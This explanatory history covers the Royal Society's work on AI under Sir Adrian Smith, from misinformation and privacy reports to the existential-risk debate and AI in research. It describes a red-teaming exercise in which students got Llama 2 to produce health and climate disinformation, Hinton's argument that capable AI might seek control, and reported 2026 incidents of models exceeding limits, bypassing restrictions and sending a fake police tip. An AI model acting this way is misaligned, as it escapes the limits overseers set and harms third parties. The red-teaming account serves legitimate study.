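# The Royal Society and artificial intelligence under Sir Adrian Smith, 2020–2025

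## The Society's work on data and AI, 2020 to early 2023

The Royal Society, founded in 1660, is the United Kingdom's national academy of sciences. It has about 1,800 Fellows, scientists whom the existing Fellows elect for life. It publishes journals, funds research and advises government, and since 2017 that advice has regularly covered data and artificial intelligence (AI). The statistician Sir Adrian Smith was its president from 30 November 2020 to 1 December 2025. During his term the Society published reports on online misinformation, privacy and the use of AI in research, took part in the debate about AI's dangers, and pressed ministers for computing power and skilled people.

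Smith is a Bayesian statistician who worked on methods that express uncertainty as probability and revise it as evidence comes in. When he became president, he had been director of the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, since 2018. He stayed there until 2023, so he led both bodies for most of his first three years as president. In September 2025, at the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *One-off evidence session with Sir Adrian Smith* (2025), he complained about how the government had organised the field. He recalled that the Turing had an "umbilical cord" to a single research council, the one for engineering and physical sciences, although AI mattered just as much to medicine and the environment.

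### How the Society gives advice

A Society report usually starts with a working group of Fellows and outside experts, led by a chair. Staff commission literature reviews and surveys for the group, hold workshops with companies and officials, and send drafts to reviewers. The Society also answers government consultations and holds meetings. AI is one of many subjects it works on. The Society lists 71 policy projects, including some on genetically modified plants and industrial waste heat.

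The Society's president chairs its governing Council, meets ministers, writes to them and to newspapers, and gives the Anniversary Address, a yearly speech to the Society. He can set priorities but does not write the reports. Frank Kelly, a Cambridge mathematician, chaired the group on misinformation, and Alison Noble, an Oxford biomedical engineer, chaired the one on privacy.

Smith told the Lords that the Society should explain to policymakers what scientists think they understand and what remains uncertain, and go no further. He called this limit "the red line". He said that science could describe the effects of global warming, for example, but could not settle the policy on gas boilers. Lord Borwick objected that where to draw the line is itself a political decision. Lord Stern, an economist, added that whether clean energy costs less than dirty energy, and what would make it cheaper,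 are very much scientific and technological questions. Smith conceded that the line was fuzzy and that Fellows disagreed about it, though as president he had leaned towards staying out of policy.

The Society's publications fit this rule only loosely. Its working groups tell ministers, regulators and companies what they should do, and Smith demanded cheaper visas and the end of A-levels in his own speeches. The rule did exclude campaigning of the kind he described to the Lords, such as calling for the closure of fossil fuel companies.

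### Misinformation and the deepfake experiment

The Society's AI programme was already running when Smith took office. In 2017 it had published *Machine learning: the power and promise of computers that learn by example*, an introduction for policymakers to systems that learn patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. *Digital technology and the planet* (2020) addressed climate change. *AI and data*, the Society's overview of the programme, lists potential gains, including buildings that waste less energy, electricity networks that make fuller use of renewables, and image recognition that tracks changes in landscapes. It also notes that data storage and AI computing themselves consume energy.

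The first large report of Smith's term, *The online information environment*, came out in January 2022, when the pandemic had made false claims about vaccines a political issue. The Home Secretary had urged social media companies to remove anti-vaccine posts, and the Labour Party had called for emergency legislation. Kelly's group advised governments and platforms not to rely on removing false content. It accepted removal for illegal material such as terrorist content. For scientific misinformation, meaning claims presented as fact that contradict the scientific consensus, it found little evidence that removal works. Banned material can move to parts of the internet that are harder to reach, and a ban can deepen the distrust that drew people to the material. Sometimes there is also no settled consensus to enforce. In May 2021, for example, Facebook dropped its ban on posts claiming that Covid-19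 was man-made.

The group preferred to leave such content up and limit its effect, by cutting off its advertising income, slowing its spread and attaching fact-check labels. Its eleven recommendations also asked

- the government to count harm to society, and not only to individuals, in its online safety law, and to pay for information literacy at all ages;
- the regulator Ofcom to look beyond the largest platforms to the fringe ones;
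- platforms to give independent researchers secure access to their data, and to find ways of countering misinformation in private messages without breaking encryption;
- funders and platforms to find lasting income for fact-checkers.

The case for restraint rested partly on a YouGov survey of 2,019 members of the British public in July 2021. When the Royal Society (2022) announced the report, it said that around one person in 20 disputed the science on vaccines or climate change. In the survey, 85 per cent thought the Pfizer vaccine safe, 80 per cent the AstraZeneca one and 74 per cent Moderna's, while 4 to 5 per cent called the vaccines "not at all safe". The one in 20 are therefore the firmest doubters, and roughly a fifth of respondents fell between them and the majority who thought Moderna's vaccine safe. On climate change, 5 per cent did not believe human activity was responsible. The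 survey measured belief at one moment, so it could not show how misinformation had affected it. Kelly's group acknowledged that nobody had yet found a good way to prove a causal link between online misinformation and offline harm.

For the same project, the Society commissioned an experiment on deepfakes, videos that a machine-learning system has altered or generated to look real. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (Lewis, Vu and colleagues, 2023) later reported it in full; one of the paper's four authors worked at the Society. The researchers recruited 1,093 people in the UK, randomly assigned them to three groups, and excluded from the results 13 who had seen the deepfake before. Everyone first watched a minute of a real interview with the actor Tom Cruise to learn how he looks and talks. One group then saw five genuine clips of him, while a second saw four of those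 clips and one high-quality deepfake. When asked whether they had noticed anything out of the ordinary, 34.1 per cent of the first group and 32.9 per cent of the second said yes, so the deepfake made no measurable difference.

The third group watched the same clips as the second, but with a warning that at least one was a deepfake, and then had to pick out the fakes. Only 21.6 per cent chose the deepfake and nothing else. About 45 per cent chose more than one video, and so mistook at least one genuine clip for a fake.

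The 21.6 per cent success rate is better than it sounds, because success required five correct judgements. Lewis and colleagues point out that a viewer who is right about any single video 65 per cent of the time, roughly the rate in earlier research, would judge all five correctly about 12 per cent of the time (0.65⁵). Among participants who chose a single video, 39.3 per cent chose the right one, about twice the rate expected from guessing. Some of those who chose several videos may have included the deepfake, but the scoring counts that as a failure.

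Still, being somewhat better than chance does not help a viewer much when most videos are real. Lewis and colleagues show why with Bayes' rule. Let π be the probability, before watching, that a video is fake; let F be the chance that the viewer recognises a fake as fake, and T the chance that the viewer recognises a genuine video as genuine. When the viewer calls a video fake, the probability of being right is

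F × π / (F × π + (1 − T) × (1 − π)).

If one video in five is fake (π = 0.2) and F and T are both 65 per cent, the result is 0.13 / 0.41, or about 32 per cent, so about two accusations in three would be wrong. A warning that raises F but lowers T can make matters worse, because viewers then catch more fakes but also distrust more real footage. The experiment gives only weak evidence that this happens, because the warned and unwarned groups answered different questions, and the number of genuine clips the unwarned viewers would have called fake is unknown.

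The finding means that the labels Kelly's group had recommended would work only if viewers trusted whoever issued them, because viewers cannot check a warning by looking harder at the video. Lewis and colleagues worried that people would dismiss such labels as politically motivated. This strengthens the case for another suggestion from Kelly's group, technology that records where a video came from and who has altered it.

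One clip of one actor is limited evidence, but *Unmasking Illusions* (2024) also found that forewarning people about the signs of a deepfake brought no significant improvement. Participants in its experiment were right 65.64 per cent of the time and put their confidence at 77.60 per cent. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites the version of the Society's experiment that appeared in 2022. The misinformation report also contributed to a red-teaming exercise in 2023, in which participants deliberately tried to make an AI system misbehave.

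### Privacy enhancing technologies

Kelly's group wanted researchers to study platform data without exposing the users. The Royal Society's *From privacy to partnership* (2023) examined how to do that with social media data or hospital records. Noble's group prepared it in close collaboration with the Turing Institute while Smith was still the institute's director. The report discussed privacy enhancing technologies, which let people analyse sensitive data while limiting what is revealed about individuals. Some encrypt data so that a computer can calculate with it without decrypting it. Others send the analysis to each hospital and return only the results, or add random noise to what an organisation collects or publishes.

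The oldest example of added noise is randomised response, which the statistician S. L. Warner proposed in 1965 for survey questions that people would rather not answer truthfully. Suppose the question is whether you have evaded tax. You toss a coin where the interviewer cannot see it. If it lands heads, you answer truthfully. If it lands tails, you toss again and say "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth.

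Someone who has evaded tax says "yes" with probability 3/4 (1/2 from the truthful branch plus 1/4 from the random one). Someone who has not says "yes" only through the random branch, with probability 1/4. A "yes" is therefore three times as likely from an evader as from an honest taxpayer, and a "no" is three times as likely from an honest taxpayer.

Differential privacy guarantees a limit on that ratio. In the form that applies here, a method is ε-differentially private if the probability of any answer under one true value is at most e^ε times its probability under any other. The largest ratio in the coin scheme is (3/4)/(1/4) = 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) derives the same value.

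One answer can change the odds about a person by at most a factor of three. If an interviewer thought beforehand that there was a 10 per cent chance you were an evader (odds of 1 to 9), your "yes" raises that to 25 per cent (odds of 3 to 9), and you can still attribute your answer to the coin.

The survey as a whole remains informative, because its designer knows exactly how much noise the coins add. If a share r of the population has evaded tax, the expected share of "yes" answers is

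y = (3/4) × r + (1/4) × (1 − r) = 1/4 + r/2,

and therefore r = 2y − 1/2. With 1,000 respondents and 350 "yes" answers, the estimate is 2 × 0.35 − 0.5 = 0.2, or 200 evaders. *Techniques d'anonymisation tabulaire* (2020) has the same rule in counts: double the observed "yes" answers and subtract half the number of respondents.

The coin tosses make the estimate less precise. With these 1,000 people, the standard error is about 3 percentage points, compared with 1.3 if everyone had simply told the truth, and matching the direct survey would take nearly six times as many respondents. The coins can also be biased. *PAS-MC* (2016) gives the general formula for recovering the true number and explains that there is no privacy if the first coin always leads to a truthful answer, and no information if it never does. If it leads to a truthful answer nine times in ten, the ratio rises from 3 to 19 and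 ε to about 2.9. Asking the same person the same question repeatedly also weakens the protection, and after five rounds with fresh tosses the ratio can reach 3⁵, or 243.

Noble's group listed the same drawbacks for differential privacy in general: it loses information unless the dataset is large, and an expert has to choose the level of protection. No standard for that choice existed, which helps explain why the first of the report's eight recommendations asked standards bodies to write some. The group had found that few potential users knew the technologies, and that public bodies in particular were unwilling to experiment with them. It wanted the public sector to go first, through small, cheap pilot projects with technology firms, and it called for a national strategy. In the announcement of 23 January, the Royal Society's *Public sector needs to adopt Privacy Enhancing Technologies to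 unlock lifesaving data* (2023), Noble warned that introducing the technologies hastily could undermine public trust.

The group was cautious in its claims for these methods, which protect data during collection or analysis but mostly do not control how anyone uses the results. The tax survey protects individual respondents, but an inspectorate could still use the total to act against a town. The group also asked regulators to investigate whether easier data sharing might assist state surveillance or entrench companies that already hold the most data.

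### Smith's own words

Smith said little about AI to the Fellows in these years. *Anniversary Day Address 2021* (Smith, 2021) did not mention it. The closest he came was to praise the Society's work on a more data-focused mathematics education and to call the growth of misinformation "a serious problem", seven weeks before Kelly's report appeared.

On 8 November 2022, Smith was due to give the Erasmus Darwin Memorial Lecture in Lichfield, titled *The Brave New World of Artificial Intelligence: Threats and Opportunities*. According to the advance notice, he would review how big data and massive computing power had changed what algorithms could do to understand and control the world, and what that meant for societies and individuals. The notice did not specify which threats he had in mind.

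Three weeks later, on 30 November, Smith (2022) mentioned AI once in *Anniversary Day Address 2022*. He put it first in a list of technologies, with quantum computing, carbon capture and renewable energy, in which a country might gain a competitive edge and then export what it had learned. On the same day, the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a machine-learning system trained on very large amounts of text). Smith spent most of the speech on the science budget, the UK's stalled entry to the European research programme Horizon Europe, and school reform. He wanted every pupil to study mathematics and science to 18 because data was becoming more important. By 2025 he was also telling the Lords that the curriculum ignored the age of AI.

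## The AI Safety Summit and the dispute over AI's risks, 2023

In May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included two Fellows, Geoffrey Hinton and Demis Hassabis. Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's systems, had just left Google to speak freely about AI's dangers. Hassabis ran Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. Heads of government began to discuss existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. That autumn the Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, prepared to host an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the wartime codebreaking centre, and the Royal Society arranged its own events for the weeks before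 it.

### Events around the summit

The Society held two workshops on AI safety that October. One, with the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which the government had created in February, looked for safety risks that AI might bring to different sciences. The other was a red-teaming exercise on disinformation. In *Science in the age of AI*, Areeq Chowdhury (2024), the Society's head of data policy, later listed both among the preparations for its 2024 report on AI in research.

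In a blog post after the summit, Smith described a "Science x AI Safety" meeting at the Society in the last week of October. Those attending included Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State at DSIT, and Alison Noble, by then a vice-president of the Society. The delegates identified near-term risks and discussed how likely each was. Smith called the meeting an official pre-summit event and wrote that its conclusions fed into the talks at Bletchley.

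A public panel followed on the evening of 25 October. The Royal Society's notice for the event, *Science x AI Safety* (2023), stressed that the organisers were acting independently of the government. The six advertised speakers included an official of the trade union Unite, a representative of Human Rights Watch, the Cambridge computer scientist Jon Crowcroft and a representative of Stability AI, a company that makes image generators. They were to discuss topics ranging from privacy and research integrity to the "existential threat", a phrase the organisers put in quotation marks.

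Sunak spoke in the Society's building the next day. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), he announced that the UK would set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models for everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. Until then only the developers had tested their systems, and he did not want them "marking their own homework". He read out the extinction statement, told the public not to lose sleep over it "right now", and acknowledged that some experts thought it would never happen. He still wanted to act because the possible loss was so large and many of the biggest developers were themselves giving the warning. He promised no new laws, doubting that anyone could write sensible ones for something they did not yet fully understand. His proposal for an expert panel, modelled on the one for climate change, led to the International AI Safety Report.

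Smith attended the summit on 1 and 2 November with other Fellows. The first roundtable in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), the UK government's summary of the opening day, was on the misuse of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. The UK and 28 other signatories agreed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety. Smith called it "a foundational document" but thought most of the hard work remained for the later summits in South Korea and France.

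After the summit, the Society and the three other national academies, which represent medicine, engineering, and the humanities and social sciences, issued a joint statement. In the British Academy's *A joint statement on the AI Safety Summit*, they called for systems to reduce both the immediate effects of AI on lives and livelihoods and "the longer-term concerns surrounding existential risk". They also wanted the public involved from the outset, and researchers from every discipline.

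The academies gave more weight to immediate risks than to existential ones, but did not treat the two as competing concerns. They wrote that longer-term risks "are important" and that near-term risks "must be addressed", because early harm could erode trust and slow the adoption of useful technology. They gave no probabilities and proposed no specific measures, so people who disagreed about the likelihood of extinction could all have signed.

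### The red-teaming exercise

On the afternoon of 25 October, 40 postgraduate students of health and climate science, all based in Greater London, tried to make a language model produce scientific falsehoods. The model was Llama 2, which the American company Meta had released for anyone to download. The Society ran the exercise with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit founded by Rumman Chowdhury and Jutta Williams. The organisers had not trained the students to attack models or screened them for skill.

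Staff of the two organisations described the results in a May 2024 Royal Society note, *Red teaming large language models (LLMs) for resilience to scientific disinformation*. Each student played two of four characters from the 2022 report on misinformation: a "Good Samaritan" who spreads falsehoods in good faith, a profiteer, an attention hacker who enjoys causing disruption, and an operator running a coordinated campaign. Each character had increasingly difficult tasks. Profiteers, for example, had to find ideas for pseudo-scientific products, and operators had to compose conspiracy theories. In two hours the students submitted more than 260 of the model's answers, and staff found apparent misinformation in most of them.

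Llama 2 generally refused to repeat well-known falsehoods about COVID-19 or to deny climate change. The students had more success on narrower subjects. According to TIME, they got it to claim that garlic and "miraculous herbs" could help prevent COVID-19 infection and that ducks could absorb air pollution. Bethan Cracknell Daniels, a dengue specialist, got it to produce an advertising campaign recommending the dengue vaccine for all children, with invented safety data, although medical advice restricted the vaccine to people who had already had the disease. On climate, it produced an advertisement for an imaginary oil-based fuel that supposedly cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 80 per cent, and an answer that cast doubt on the human role in rising carbon dioxide.

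A student playing the Good Samaritan, a well-meaning user, asked about long Covid, and the model replied that there was no such thing. Safeguards against harmful requests do not help in such a case, because the request was harmless. Staff wrote in their findings that the safeguards were effective with Good Samaritans, especially on well-documented topics, but in their conclusions they counted Good Samaritans among those who had produced misinformation effectively.

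This small exercise showed that people with scientific training but no preparation could obtain persuasive falsehoods from this model within two hours. It did not measure how often the safeguards fail, because the 260 answers, six or seven per student, were the ones the students chose to submit. For at least some tasks, they were told to submit only once the model had produced something misleading. The note gives no count of failed attempts. The organisers also graded the answers themselves, using a simplified scoring scheme.

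The exercise also did not measure the danger to the public. No comparison group wrote disinformation without AI, so it is unknown how much Llama 2 added to what a determined liar could already do. Nobody tested whether readers would believe or share the answers. One participant thought the model's output was still easier to spot than good human disinformation, but expected that to change soon. The staff acknowledged that their results applied only to Llama 2 and that their British volunteers might not represent users elsewhere. In a broader study that the BMJ Group publicised, researchers examined the safeguards against health disinformation in several assistants, including ones based on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2.

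Meta sent an observer and promised to use the findings to strengthen its safeguards. Afterwards, the students reported less concern about misinformation in their own fields and more confidence in using language models for research.

Smith's claims about the exercise grew stronger over time. In his blog post he wrote that it had been "possible" to produce false scientific information in a few hours, which the results support. A year later, in *Anniversary Day Address 2024* (Smith, 2024), he told the Fellows that the exercise had shown how easy it was to circumvent the safeguards, but did not mention that the safeguards had mostly worked against the best-known falsehoods.

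### Smith on existential risk

In the same blog post, Smith wrote that much of the media coverage of the summit had emphasised risks that "may, or may not, emerge". He acknowledged that senior figures, "including some of the Society's own Fellows", had warned of existential risk, but did not name them. He advised readers to separate reality from hype, because the hype could distract from problems "that we know need to be addressed". His examples were digital privacy, bias in decision-making tools, online misinformation and the effects on jobs. He cited the Society's reports on privacy and misinformation.

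Smith claimed that the evidence for AI's present harms was better than the evidence for existential risk, and that talk of existential risk could draw attention away from those harms. He did not deny that AI might one day threaten humanity. Hinton could accept the point about evidence and still want action because, as Sunak argued at the Society, a small or uncertain chance of an enormous loss can justify precautions. Smith's claim about attention is separate, and researchers can test it.

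Smith (2023) gave his *Anniversary Day Address 2023* on 30 November, four weeks after the summit. He spoke mainly about climate change, biodiversity and the future of British science, but near the end he discussed AI as a threat to elections. Many countries, probably including the UK, were about to vote. He called misinformation's danger to democracy "real" but admitted that nobody knew how great it was. He cited the Society's finding that one person in 20 disputed the science, but that survey predated ChatGPT and covered scientific beliefs, so it is poor evidence about AI-written propaganda in an election. Smith took the summit as a sign that societies could prepare, and did not mention existential risk.

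Smith returned to the dispute in his 2024 address, this time without using the word "hype". He said some Fellows believed AI posed an existential threat to humanity, while others believed its benefits would be "many, varied and rich". He thought the division reflected the uncertainty of cutting-edge research, and offered the Society as a convener and "a place of open, evidence based debate".

This fits the "red line" that Smith later described to the Lords better than the blog post does, since he reported a disagreement among scientists without taking a side. But he wrongly treated expecting great benefits and fearing catastrophe as opposing views. Hassabis holds both; he had signed the extinction statement, and in October 2024 he shared a Nobel Prize for using AI to predict protein structures. Smith named Hassabis and Hinton in the address as Nobel laureates but did not mention their warnings.

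### The distraction argument

Hinton fears the systems that AI companies are trying to build, which would be more capable than people and pursue goals on their own. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more control over one's surroundings, so such a system might seek control without being asked. People might then be unable to regain control from something that plans better than they do. Hinton has also pointed out that copies of a digital model can share what each has learned far faster than people can. No system of the kind he feared existed in 2023, so his argument was an extrapolation. Those who raised the alarm replied that safeguards take years to develop, so waiting for proof could mean starting too late.

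Even if warnings of extinction are wrong, they do not necessarily harm the effort against bias or misinformation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, reconstructs the distraction argument and questions its steps. In one version, talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, which draw attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT brought the investment, and the faster development then caused the fear. Smith likewise describes the alarm as following "swiftly" after ChatGPT. More investment also does not necessarily reduce concern about present harms. The analysis finds some merit in a version about technology executives, who can divert attention when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves. Yet their companies also show strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands.

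Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested the effect on public opinion. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants. The researchers showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, and then measured their concerns. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Participants were also much more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones, so the warnings had not displaced the problems on Smith's list.

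This is good evidence against the idea that an individual has a fixed stock of worry. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, points out that it does not settle what happens in governments, where agenda-setting, funding, expertise and regulators' attention remain open questions. Ministers' time and research budgets are limited, unlike the concern people can express in a survey. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes claimed only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

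Sunak had included bias in the AI Safety Institute's work, but in February 2025 the government that succeeded his renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institute thus gave less attention to one of the known problems Smith had raised. But ministers cited national security and crime as their reasons, so the change is weak evidence that talk of extinction was to blame.

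Experts do not divide neatly into those concerned about present harms and those concerned about future ones. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked experts which three of 24 kinds of risk concerned them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 26.8 per cent of experts picked, followed by the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so the leading concern drew only about twice the share expected by chance.

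Incidents in 2026 also blurred Smith's distinction between known problems and risks that may or may not emerge. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reported that the American company's Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions on data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of the cases in the report to be minimal. In July one of the company's models sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

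The institute that Sunak had announced at the Society encountered similar behaviour. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 exceeded the limits of a hacking test in nine of the institute's 43 runs, and its actions affected real people and organisations. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, and it was running without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks.

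In September, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an agent bypassed its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) explained how the company confines models to closed environments during research, monitors them when its own staff use them, and protects against misuse and misaligned behaviour after release.

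In these incidents, models acted outside the limits that people had set, and Hinton's argument extrapolates from this behaviour. The incidents did not threaten anyone's survival, and they do not show that a later system will. Extinction is still a forecast, but this behaviour now belongs with privacy and bias among the problems "that we know need to be addressed".

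## The 2024 report on AI in scientific research

In 2023, Alison Noble was leading another working group at the Society, which published *Science in the age of AI* on 28 May 2024. According to the Royal Society, the report examined how AI was transforming the methods and nature of science, what opportunities, limits and risks this brought, and how governments, universities, companies and funders could best support the use of AI in research.

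The nine members included Peter Dayan, director of a Max Planck institute in Germany; Sabina Leonelli, a philosopher of science; and researchers from Siemens and Microsoft. In *AI in research*, a talk to the UK Research Integrity Office, Chowdhury (2024) listed the evidence that staff had gathered for the members since 2022. It included more than 30 interviews, five roundtables, and workshops in Washington and Beijing. More than 100 scientists contributed. The Society also commissioned a taxonomy of the AI techniques scientists use, a historical review of earlier disruptive technologies, and a review of patents.

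For the patent review, the consultancy IP Pragmatics examined filings up to 2021 and found that about 74 per cent of AI filings dated from the previous five years. China accounted for about 62 per cent of the patents, while the United States led on value. The UK ranked tenth in the world, and in the life sciences it came second in Europe, behind Germany. The figures end the year before ChatGPT appeared, so they don't cover the rise of generative AI. They also reflect where companies and universities expected to make money, which is a poor guide to where AI had improved science.

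The report has chapters on how AI is transforming research, on integrity, on skills and collaboration between disciplines, on the private sector, and on ethics and safety. Case studies cover climate science, new materials and the diagnosis of rare diseases. The group found AI in use across the sciences, and thought generative tools were promising for routine work such as coding, translating papers and processing unstructured data. Clifford Lynch, who directed the Coalition for Networked Information in the United States, wrote in *UK Royal Society Report on Science and AI* on the day of publication that the report overlapped considerably with American reports. He thought the Society's report was wider ranging.

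The group made four recommendations:

- Governments, funders and AI developers should improve access to essential infrastructure, for example through shared "CERN-style" computing facilities.
- Funders and developers should make AI tools accessible and usable for scientists. The group also wanted more researchers to become literate in AI.
- Funders and scientific communities should ensure that AI-based research follows open science principles. Developers might, for instance, agree to show researchers the data on which they trained a model.
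- Scientific communities should build the capacity to oversee AI systems and ensure their ethical use, with red teaming as one possible method.

None of the four includes a deadline or a sum of money. The Royal Society acknowledged that the report did not cover the provision of high-performance computing or the potential of artificial general intelligence, and did not break down in detail the skills people would need.

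### Why the results are hard to check

Scientists trust a finding partly because others can repeat the work. In a conventional analysis, the author states the method, and a sceptic with the same data can check each step. A deep neural network turns inputs into outputs using millions or billions of numbers adjusted during training. Its users may not be able to say why it gave a particular answer, and it can be right for a bad reason. A model that reads chest scans, for example, might learn to recognise the scanner of a hospital with many sick patients. It would do well at that hospital and fail elsewhere.

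Other researchers could discover this by testing the model on new scans, but they would need the model and often the code, the original data and enough computing power. Companies may keep their models secret, and hospitals have to protect their patients' privacy. Noble's group worried most about results that nobody can explain and outsiders cannot reproduce. In the Royal Society's announcement of the report, *Opaque AI research tools could undermine trust and accuracy of scientific findings* (2024), Noble compared an AI system to a scientific peer, whose insights may be valuable but whom "you would expect to be able to verify".

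Three weeks before the report appeared, on 8 May 2024, the journal *Nature* published a paper on AlphaFold 3, a Google DeepMind system that predicts how proteins interact with drugs and DNA. The paper did not include the code, and many scientists protested that they could not test the system properly. Google DeepMind released the code for academic use on 11 November.

Scientists arguably do not need to understand a tool if its predictions keep coming true. AlphaFold's earlier versions earned their reputation in CASP, a competition in which teams predict protein structures before the organisers reveal the experimental answers. Nobody had to explain how the network reached its predictions, because the test was independent of the network. This is a good argument against requiring an explanation, provided the test is as independent as it looks.

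### Data leakage

Researchers usually test a model on cases they have held back from training. If information about those cases influences the model anyway, the test is too easy. This problem, called data leakage, can make a model appear accurate even when the data are pure noise.

A researcher could label 40 patients "ill" or "healthy" by tossing a coin for each, then record 10,000 yes-or-no measurements per patient, such as whether a certain gene is unusually active. Because none of the measurements has anything to do with the coin, any rule derived from them would be right about new patients only 50 per cent of the time on average.

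A measurement matches a patient if it is "yes" for someone labelled ill or "no" for someone labelled healthy. On average each measurement matches 20 of the 40 patients, but some do much better by luck. The probability that a given one matches at least 30 is

P(X ≥ 30) = [C(40, 30) + C(40, 31) + … + C(40, 40)] / 2⁴⁰ ≈ 0.0011,

where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k patients out of 40. Among 10,000 measurements, about 11 will do this well. Suppose a careless researcher picks those 11 and lets them vote, so that a patient counts as ill if at least six of them are "yes".

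The researcher only now sets ten patients aside for a test. Each of the 11 measurements has about a 76 per cent chance of matching any given patient, so the majority has about a 97 per cent chance of being right. Although the rule is worthless, it will usually get at least nine of the ten test patients right.

The mistake was to choose the measurements using all 40 patients, including the ten in the test. If the researcher had set those ten aside first and used only the other 30 to choose, both the measurements and the vote would have matched the test patients half the time. *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2009), a textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, reports a simulation of a similar mistake with 50 cases and 5,000 measurements. The apparent error rate was 3 per cent and the true one 50 per cent.

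Published research contains many such errors. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), by the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan, lists 17 fields in which researchers had reported leakage, affecting 294 papers. The two also re-examined forecasts of civil war, in which complex machine-learning models had seemed far better than older statistical methods. After they corrected the errors, the complex models did not substantially outperform logistic regression, which is decades old. The survey does not give an error rate for science as a whole, because it covers only papers that somebody had already checked.

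Leakage strengthens the group's case for open code and data but weakens its case for explainable models, which would do less to catch this kind of error. Anyone can see how the 11-vote rule reaches its answer, yet the rule is useless. Readers who know only that it scored 97 per cent on held-back patients have no reason to be suspicious, but they could find the fault by reading the code or trying the rule on other patients.

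In *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*, published two years after the report, Noble (2026) described a system that still lacked such checks. She wrote that peer reviewers cannot reproduce the models in the papers they judge, so they have to trust the authors' descriptions. Several disciplines now have reporting checklists, but few journals or conferences insist on rigorous evaluation. She found opaque models particularly concerning because they make it easier for researchers to accept a wrong answer that matches their own hypothesis.

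### The forums of 2024

Two weeks after publication, on 11 and 12 June 2024, the Society hosted a forum with the US National Academy of Sciences. Noble co-chaired the organising committee and presented her group's report alongside one by President Biden's science advisers. The organisers did not ask the participants for joint recommendations.

According to *An inflection point for scientific research*, the National Academy of Sciences' summary of the forum, Victoria Stodden of the University of Southern California argued that researchers would become less and less able to explain their discoveries. She wanted science to put more weight on whether others can verify a result, using agreed benchmarks and computations that anyone can inspect. Noble's group had asked for openness partly to make AI's conclusions easier to understand, whereas Stodden would accept less understanding if the checks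 were good enough.

Mark Kelson, a statistician at the University of Exeter, proposed random checks of recent papers, modelled on a system at the Sainsbury Laboratory in Cambridge. Such checks can also produce new findings. Kelson described a student project that re-examined papers with open data and found that wearing masks against COVID-19 had also reduced the transmission of flu by about 6 per cent. Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist, suggested that AI systems could help to reproduce published work. This would make checking less work, but the systems would still need the data and code.

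On 18 November the Society and Google DeepMind held the AI for Science Forum in London, a week after the company had released AlphaFold 3's code. Noble's group had named DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, among the companies with considerable influence over scientific fields, and warned that proprietary tools limit reproducibility. The Society was working with a company whose practices it wanted to change, which gave it a chance to press for openness but also a reason to soften its criticism.

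Eleven days later, in his *Anniversary Day Address 2024*, Smith told the Fellows that the forum had gathered "a glittering array" of scientists and thought leaders. He said AI could act as a tutor, peer or assistant and work at a pace and scale that scientists could not previously reach. He listed the report's four recommendations and referred to challenges "both technical and ethical". He did not mention the irreproducible studies that the Society had warned about when it announced the report.

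### "Good at AI" or "good at science"

Noble's group suspected that the reward system made these problems worse. Funders and journals like new methods, so a scientist who uses a fashionable one may get grants and publications that careful conventional work would not. The group feared that researchers were under pressure to be "good at AI" at the expense of being "good at science". Universities also give little credit for working across disciplines, although modelling a disease takes people who understand the disease and people who understand the model. Chowdhury's slides included a remark that everybody wants the "sparkly fountain" while few think about the plumbing. Data curators, who find the faults in a dataset before anyone trains a model on it, also lack recognition.

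In 2024 this was mostly the opinion of the scientists the Society had consulted. Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) have since provided large-scale evidence in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*. They used a language model to identify AI-assisted work among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier.

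The results were less favourable for science as a whole. Hao and colleagues placed papers on a map, with similar papers close together, and measured how much of it the research covered. AI-assisted research covered a 4.63 per cent smaller area, and scientists engaged with one another's work 22 per cent less. They think AI draws scientists towards questions that already have plenty of data. A scientist can benefit from moving to such a field, even if science loses variety when thousands do the same.

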